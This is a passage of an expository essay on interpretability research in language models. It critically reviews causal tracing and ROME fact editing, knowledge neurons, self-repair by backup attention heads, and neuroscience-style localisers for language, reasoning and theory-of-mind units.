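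*Mind Readers* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, says that language models use a "small, specialized set of internal connections to handle social reasoning". The experiments don't support "specialized", since changing these connections also harms copying and exam performance. The release also quotes one of the researchers, Zhaozhuo Xu, on parameters "in charge of a specific task". He hoped that future models might save energy by activating only the parameters a task needs, and did not claim to have found such parameters. The result offers little help with that plan, because it shows only that the models do worse when these parameters change, not that they could answer the questions without the rest of the network.

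In the news article *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, Petrova (2025) took the harmlessness of random changes as a sign that the parameters have a specialised function. In the press release, Denghui Zhang, another of the researchers, more cautiously suggests that models make social inferences using their general mechanisms for tracking the positions of words and the relationships between them. Apart from its emphasis on position, his account fits the evidence much better than the idea that a set of parameters is reserved for social reasoning.

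## Locating facts in a language model and editing them

A single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, is a much smaller target than theory of mind, and researchers can replace it as well as destroy it. They can change "Paris" to "Rome", then check whether the model gives the new answer when the question is reworded and still puts other landmarks in the right cities. Experiments since 2022 indicate that even when changing one layer achieves all this, it is poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

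### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records all its activations as it predicts "Paris". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls. In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but restores the activation from the clean run at one token and one layer.

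The indirect effect of the activation $h_i^\ell$, at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, is the probability that this restoration recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, with } h_i^\ell \text{ restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Paris})$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 5% with the noise and 35% after the restoration, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring an activation raises the probability of "Paris".

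Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example) recovered 8.7 of them. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

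At the last subject token, restoring only the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Each restoration in this comparison covered several neighbouring layers, because a single layer contributes little, so the map cannot identify an exact layer.

Meng and colleagues tested whether a large effect at "Tower" meant only that the model had worked out which landmark the prompt names. They restored activations in low layers while holding the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The restoration then lost its effect, so the middle feed-forward layers must process the name further. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers add what the model has learned about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention heads in higher layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

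### From tracing to editing

They then tried to rewrite facts at the place the tracing had indicated. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the down-projection matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory. The neuron activations at the last subject token form a key $k$, and the layer's output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. To move the Eiffel Tower, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix to

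$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several contexts. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys commonly occur and helps limit the disturbance to them. The update can alter all of the roughly ten million weights in the matrix, but only in one coordinated pattern. It is therefore confined to one layer, not to a few weights.

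Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for the purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both in the original prompts and in rephrased ones. It also shows how often the model still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
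|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The project's website, also called *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reports that a larger model, GPT-J, used the Eiffel Tower's new location in very different contexts.

Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect was largest. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the new fact, and the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

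### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The match between layers 15 and 18 is between averages. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, a fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to change there than a fact that traces to layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise, and then tested how well they could predict this score.

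| Used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing the tracing result added 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

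The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation between layers probably comes from the last layer being a bad choice. Edits at the other layers nearly always succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain.

Hase and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment that left more variation for tracing to explain. They added three editing methods, one that spreads ROME's change over several layers and two that use ordinary training on either one layer or five. They also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gave under noise, and forcing the right answer when the subject was noisy. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing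 added only about 3 points even when the task was forcing the right answer from a noisy subject, which is the task most like causal tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when they scored rephrased prompts or similar subjects.

Tracing has been a better guide to which token to edit. Edits work better on average at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues found. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the same result in models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, even though those models could in principle have gathered the information at any token.

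### How an edit can work where tracing finds little

The residual stream helps explain this result. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 2 units in favour of "Paris" at the token "Tower". An edit at layer 12 that adds 30 units in favour of "Rome" will outweigh their total of 10, even though layer 12 did not contribute to "Paris" before the edit. An edit at layer 3 can do the same, as long as the layers in between pass its contribution on. Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

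They are not fully satisfied with this explanation, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers can damage it badly. But Meng and colleagues had cited a study that found the order of the layers matters little. Either way, the successful edits show that the model tolerates a new contribution at many depths.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give an example in which the edited answer seems to take a different route through the model. They converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into word predictions after every layer while the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the intact model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced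 the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. However, this is only one example, and ROME chooses its new value to make the answer as probable as possible, so "Germany" might appear early because the edit promotes it strongly, even if it takes the usual route.

### What tracing and editing each measure

Hase and colleagues distinguish what causal tracing finds from what editing finds, without concluding that tracing is wrong. On their account, tracing finds the activations that carry enough information about the subject, on a particular prompt, to restore the right answer, while editing finds weights that a researcher can change to make the model give another answer. An edit may work at any of several layers, so its success at one layer doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

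This reply is convincing, but if the two methods address different questions, a successful edit cannot confirm a tracing result. Tracing also doesn't directly show where in the weights training stored the fact, since it restores activations, not weights. It tests whether an activation is sufficient, so other parts of the network might carry the same information.

Tracing results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". If tracing found where a fact is permanently stored, rephrasing the prompt should not shift the result by eight layers. The variation is less surprising if tracing follows information through one run, because different sentences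 may use the same information at different depths. These are case studies, so they do not show how large the variation usually is.

Researchers still differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses causal tracing to choose layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and interprets sharp peaks in the results as signs of localised storage. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, skips tracing and uses a software library's default layer. Park and Jo run causal tracing but choose the layers by trying edits and measuring the results, which is the most direct way to find out which layers to edit.

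### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

An edit at one location is better evidence that a function is located there if the same edit fails elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case that seemed to pass this test. Earlier researchers had looked for attention heads involved in truthfulness by training a classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. They picked the 16 of 1,024 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. To the output of these heads they added a fixed vector pointing from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones, which made the model more truthful.

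Wang and Veitch repeated this on Alpaca-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of the same size, which often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would count that as good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

But the choice of heads and the design of the edit relied on the same activations. At a head whose activations barely separate true answers from false ones, the averages give a noisy direction, so the edit may fail there even though a better one would work. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit at each set of heads. The best edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an update to the attention outputs of every layer, which was their benchmark for the best achievable result. The best edits at random sets of heads often worked just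 as well.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough to match the benchmark, though the classifiers had not been especially accurate at any of them. Because several heads work individually, matching the benchmark with one head does not show that it is the single location of truthfulness.

Each single-head edit writes its change through one head, but the equations allow the size of that change to depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit could use information from the other heads. This doesn't undermine the comparison between chosen and random heads, because both kinds of edit could use that information.

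A defender of the original result could argue that the simple edit is more informative because it pushes along a direction that already separates true from false answers, whereas a trained edit may install a behaviour that the head had no part in before. The simple edit's success suggests that the chosen heads carry usable information about truth, and they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions even with trained edits. But carrying such information is not enough to show that truthfulness is located in those heads. Wang and Veitch suggest that monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require those heads to be the only ones that control it, or at least to be necessary. They argue that any useful notion of localisation requires the chosen location to be better than a random one.

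### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have made the even narrower claim that a fact resides in a handful of neurons. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for the two to five feed-forward neurons they associated with a fact. They found these neurons by gradually increasing each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adding up how steeply the probability of the right answer changed along the way. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and had little effect on other answers.

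Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In the language model BERT, the search selected one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. When Niu and colleagues set that neuron to zero, other plural words such as "several" and "both" also became less probable, although the search had not used them.

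So the neuron does seem to be related to plurals. But "scattered" also became less probable, and although it occurs more often with plural nouns, it can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Suppressing the neurons also had a weak effect, changing the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. The results for facts are similarly weak. In tests cited by Niu and colleagues, editing through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of attempts, depending on the model and the set of facts. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on CounterFact, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit.

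The small number of neurons is partly a product of the search. In Niu and colleagues' version, a neuron must score highly on a set share of the prompts, initially 70%, and they adjust that share until between two and five neurons are left. A capacity spread over hundreds of neurons could therefore still yield a short list. This also weakens their argument that facts and grammar may share a mechanism because the search localises both about equally well. They also measured how similar the scores were across prompts, which does not depend on these thresholds, and found comparable values for grammar and facts, but two different mechanisms could each produce consistent scores.

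### How far an edit reaches

Niu and colleagues also tested whether a ROME edit changes what follows from the edited fact. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output that a lawyer treats a toothache, it still gave a dentist as the answer for "tooth pain". After they changed Canada's capital to Rome, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The "tooth pain" failure is more serious, because Rome could still be Italy's capital after the Canada edit, and Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that the two directions of a fact need separate edits.

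Earlier tests had shown a similar limit. If an edit changes where someone studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about which city they studied in should also change, from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues cite results in which edits carried over to rephrased prompts about 90% of the time, but to consequences like this one only about 50% of the time. An edit can therefore reliably change one answer without changing all the other answers that follow from the new fact.

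About 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token, so it barely tests edits with longer answers. When Park and Jo tested these in 2026, editing was much less effective in the diffusion models than in comparable ordinary ones, although the best place to edit was the same. Diffusion models fill in an answer over several steps, but the edit had been fitted only to the state in which the whole answer was still blank. Fitting the edit to partly filled answers as well restored much of the lost performance.

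Editing a rule may require changes in several places. A model can express the rule for a circle's area as a formula, in words, or by working out the area of a particular circle. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tracing formulas and descriptions to earlier layers and particular instances to middle layers, and proposes editing several groups of layers together. These locations again come from causal tracing, which doesn't by itself show that they are the best layers to edit.

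An edit can also damage the model's general performance. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose about fiftyfold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as "China" was. The number that ROME divides by then falls far outside its normal range, which makes the change to the weights very large. An edit with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt caused no such damage, nor did one that began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token long. The calculation may fail at the first token because that token often carries massive activations, which may make its key unlike those of other tokens.

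### Removing knowledge from a known location

Location also matters for removing facts, because a model may still contain a fact that it no longer outputs. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing mostly selects components that extract a fact after the model has looked it up, and that edits and removals are more robust if they target the look-up itself. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing scores are a poor guide to editing, because that finding does not extend to every method of localisation.

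To compare such methods, researchers need to know where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localisation method to supply the answer would be circular, because a second method would then score well by agreeing with the first. *LACUNA* instead fixes which parameters will store certain information before the model is trained on it, so that researchers can check whether a removal method finds those parameters. A method that fails this test has a clear problem, but one that passes may still fail on an ordinary model, where training could have spread each fact over many layers.

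## Components that take over when others are removed

An edit can succeed at a layer that contributed little to the original answer. Ablation can lead to the opposite error, making an important component look unimportant. Removing a component that normally contributes a lot to the output may barely change it, because other components compensate within the same run. Researchers first described this effect, called self-repair, in language models while studying how a small model chooses between two names.

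### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

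Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

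### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though the removal should have ruined the model's performance.

Several other heads then contributed much more to the right answer. Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name movers, though the number depends on an arbitrary cutoff for effect size. Four closely resembled the name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names about equally and one favoured the wrong name. The two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit also changed, and one of them began to raise it. The model evidently has no matching set of spare name movers.

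Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. Removing one head at a time understates the contribution of both groups, because the backups compensate for the loss of a name mover, and a backup has little effect while the name movers are working.

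For the same reason, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour may still leave out its backups. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of heads $K$ from the proposed circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compare the remaining logit differences $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A large gap means that the circuit and the model respond differently when the same components are removed. The circuit, including the backups, reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, and the gap was small for random choices of $K$. But a search for the worst choices found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference, so the circuit left out something important even with the backups included.

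### How much the repair varies

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

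That study removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less after the removal.

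Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when removing single heads on ordinary text. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect, DE, is what its output itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. The other quantity is the total change in that logit when they replace the head's output with one from unrelated text. Self-repair is the difference:

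$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from head to head and, for the same head, from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the damage, so the model predicted the token better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the damage was repaired.

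Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. Before the model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as rough. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head, the remaining contributions grew on 91% of tokens with resampling and on every token with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the logit of the right token, although the head had been supporting it.

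### Do the backups switch on?

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, with every component intact. The term "backup", which suggests a component that is inactive until another one fails, describes them only on this task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on even there. Instead of only deleting a component's signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no information about which of two answers is right) to −1 (the signal for the wrong answer). A component that switched on after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then more. They found that the contribution of a later component, $E$, follows a nearly straight line:

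$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. In the intact model the two cancel, so the component contributes nothing. When a researcher removes the signal, the contribution rises to 0.5, although the component's response rule has not changed.

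In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted this line, all with a negative $\gamma$. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because they promote or suppress words about truth, so other components may behave differently. They also acknowledge that testing only a few signal strengths cannot rule out every other smooth curve.

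*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures self-repair in the larger GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. The model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components outside the group of heads already known to suppress copying. Those components could include some that oppose the signal but had not been identified, so the result doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues. Self-repair is not just a side effect of deleting a head's output, because the same study also found it after storing the weights of retrieval heads less precisely.

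### Every subset of twelve neurons

The opposite error is to assume that a model computes an answer in a particular group of components because removing them changes the answer. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons would also produce it. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

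In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz chose 12 neurons mainly by how much the model's preference for the right option fell when each was set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the preference by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the preference by at most 1%.

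The two ablations give different results because the neurons' activations, like massive activations, hardly vary. They had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so resampling replaces each value with almost the same one. The neurons therefore don't seem to carry information about particular capitals. They could still act as a switch for two-option questions, which resampling wouldn't reveal because every replacement value came from a question of that kind.

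The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly with enough confidence, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a question about the first step alone. The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate name above the right answer.

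| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed, depending on the question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped by either of two groups with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |

In a second set of 12 neurons, which Yavuz chose by zero ablation, zeroing the activations was this time about as damaging as resampling them from another question. The activations of these neurons do vary with the question. Even so, copying activations from an unrelated two-step question into the first set also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the flip comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than from supplying "Simba".

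Separate groups that could each flip the answer were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is to be expected. If two groups can each lower the difference by 3, either can flip an answer that leads by 2, but neither alone can flip one that leads by 5. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

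The study is small, has a single author and changes activations only at the last token. Its result also differs from self-repair, where other heads preserve the right answer when the name movers fail. In Yavuz's experiment, the answer changes even though the second group is untouched, so that group cannot preserve the answer by itself. The separate groups are places where a researcher can change the answer, like the layers at which an edit to a fact succeeds, and need not be complete copies of the computation.

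*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives more direct evidence that more than one circuit can produce the same behaviour. It describes two circuits that both choose the right name every time on the indirect-object task but share only 4.1% of their combined components and connections. Someone who found only one of them could mistake it for the model's mechanism. Joshi and colleagues write that ablating a circuit demonstrates an effect of that ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". It is still unclear how much each circuit contributes when the whole model is running.

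### Combining the ablations

Researchers can avoid dismissing a component whose removal has a small effect by first comparing that effect with the component's direct effect. A large direct effect with little damage from removal suggests self-repair. This comparison won't reveal a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single ablations in the intact model and 50% for guessing.

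Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not expose the backups, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to general disruption. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the heads they had identified at their normal outputs, performance fell sharply, which confirms that the identified heads do much of the repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison by neuroscientists working with mice. Activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced one side of the cortex, but not after they silenced both.

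Joint ablation results should be checked with resampling, because setting many heads to zero at once can break a model by feeding it abnormal values. If resampling the heads together also does more damage than the sum of their individual effects, lost information is the more likely cause. But resampling shouldn't replace zero ablation altogether, because resampling alone would have made Yavuz's capital-city neurons look irrelevant, although the model relies on their constant value.

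A circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be the only one. To check, a researcher can exclude its components and search for a second circuit that also produces the behaviour. The researcher can then remove each circuit from the whole model, first separately and then together, using resampled activations. If the behaviour survives the removal of either circuit alone but not of both together, each circuit can substitute for the other. If it survives the removal of both, the model has another way to produce it. Failing to find a second circuit is weaker evidence, because the result depends on where the researcher looked. Even Yavuz's exhaustive test covered only the subsets of 12 neurons chosen in advance.

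## Language units found with methods from brain imaging

Researchers found most of the circuits and neuron groups in the earlier cases by intervening on the network. Neuroscientists can rarely do this in a healthy brain, so they often start by comparing activity. They scan people reading two sets of text that differ in one respect, and select the brain areas that respond more to one set. They call such a contrast a localiser. Researchers can use the same contrast in a language model, then remove the selected parts to test whether the model needs them.

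### Sentences against non-words

The usual localiser for language compares sentences with strings of non-words such as "momp" and "detlerence". Both require reading, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises what neuroscientists have learned from this contrast. The regions that respond more to sentences form the human language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It responds weakly to non-words and is not selective for music or arithmetic. Brain damage provides further evidence that the network is specialised, because people with damage confined to these regions can have severe language problems and still calculate, reason and work out what others believe.

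AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from this research to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They studied 18 models in all, ten of them in the language experiments. Their "units" are entries of the residual stream after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries has 131,072 units. For each unit they recorded the size of the activation at the last token, ignoring its sign. They then ranked the units by a standard statistic for comparing two averages:

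$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average size of the activation on sentences ($S$) or non-words ($N$), $s$ is its standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of inputs.

A high $t$ means the difference is reliable, not that it is large. Suppose one unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a $t$ of about 11. Another unit averages 4 on sentences and 3 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 4. Its difference is five times as large, but its $t$ is about 2.7, so it ranks far lower.

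### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 0.125% to 1% of the units. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model, and averaged the results over three such sets. The table shows average accuracy on three collections of tests, two about grammar and one about broader understanding. The last row averages the published scores of all ten models.

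| | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.70% | 45.43% | 38.21% | 60.25% |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.76% | 69.33% | 36.86% | 72.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.05% | 75.43% | 55.88% | 76.09% |
| Ten models | 73.3% | 61.0% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

In Gemma-2B, the top 0.125% is 46 units. Without them, the model's accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair fell from 81% to 56% (chance is 50%). Removing the same top share of units had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With its top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still completed the sentence correctly after random removals.

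Removing random units also noticeably harmed Gemma-2B, lowering its average by more than nine points. The drop would be about this large if two of the three random sets had almost no effect and the third did nearly as much damage as the language units. The published average is not enough to confirm this, but a random set could do that much damage if it happened to include a unit that the whole model depends on, such as one with massive activations. The language units might include some of these too, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not report whether they do.

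Like the human language network, the selected units responded more to sentences than to arithmetic equations, computer code or random characters. Small sets of these units also predicted people's brain activity during sentence reading better than random units did, although this advantage disappeared in larger sets.

Removing a model's language units, however, does not produce the selective loss that can follow brain damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task presented in words. They attribute this to language models receiving only language as input. But a model can also complete "18 + 5 =" or a line of code, and the language units respond less to these kinds of input. The paper does not report whether a model can still complete them after the units are removed, so the units might belong to a language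 module or to mechanisms that the model needs for any text.

### Hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed localisers for two other brain networks. One network becomes more active as tasks get harder, and its localiser compares hard sums with easy ones. The other is involved in theory of mind, and its localiser compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, maps or other records, much like the control suggested above for Wu and colleagues' theory-of-mind parameters. For each contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of units from ten models.

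The results were much weaker than for language. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, average accuracy across the ten models fell from 37.5% to 34.3%, compared with 35.7% after random removals. Several intact models had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much. On false-belief questions, the average fell from 61.7% to 50.9%, compared with 53.8% after random removals.

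AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialisation for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four, but some of the published scores do not fit these claims well. The researchers expected the hard-sum units to matter most for difficult questions, and name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of the models with this pattern. However, removing those units lowered its score by 14 points on the easiest questions and by fewer than five on the hardest. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered the false-belief score from 81.8% to 77.1%, while removing random units lowered it to 46.9%.

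Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the same researchers, tested both localisers more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and five models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. In each model, they set either the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1% to zero, drawing the random group 15 times per model. They then gave the model three theory-of-mind tests or tests of mathematical and visual reasoning.

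Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any test. On the main mathematics test, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. Removing the units selected for one domain also didn't harm that domain most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic localiser's units lowered scores more than removing the theory-of-mind localiser's units.

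The result for the bottom units is less strange given how they were selected. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but chose those with the lowest $t$ values, which would be strongly negative. Such units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, so they are not inactive during arithmetic. Units with a $t$ near zero would have been a better control.

The theory-of-mind localiser may also have selected many units by chance, because it uses only ten stories of each kind. With so few stories, about 1% of units would have a $t$ above 2.5 even if no unit truly distinguished beliefs from photographs. A localiser that always takes the top 1% would select these units anyway.

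### Why a selective unit may not matter

More stories would remove the noise, but a unit's selectivity could still differ from its causal importance. The damage from deleting a unit depends on how active it is and how strongly it affects later layers, whereas a localiser measures only how reliably its activation differs between two conditions. If a unit is equally active on hard and easy sums, the localiser won't select it, even if the model needs it for both. The localiser may also select a unit that distinguishes hard from easy sums perfectly but that later layers don't use.

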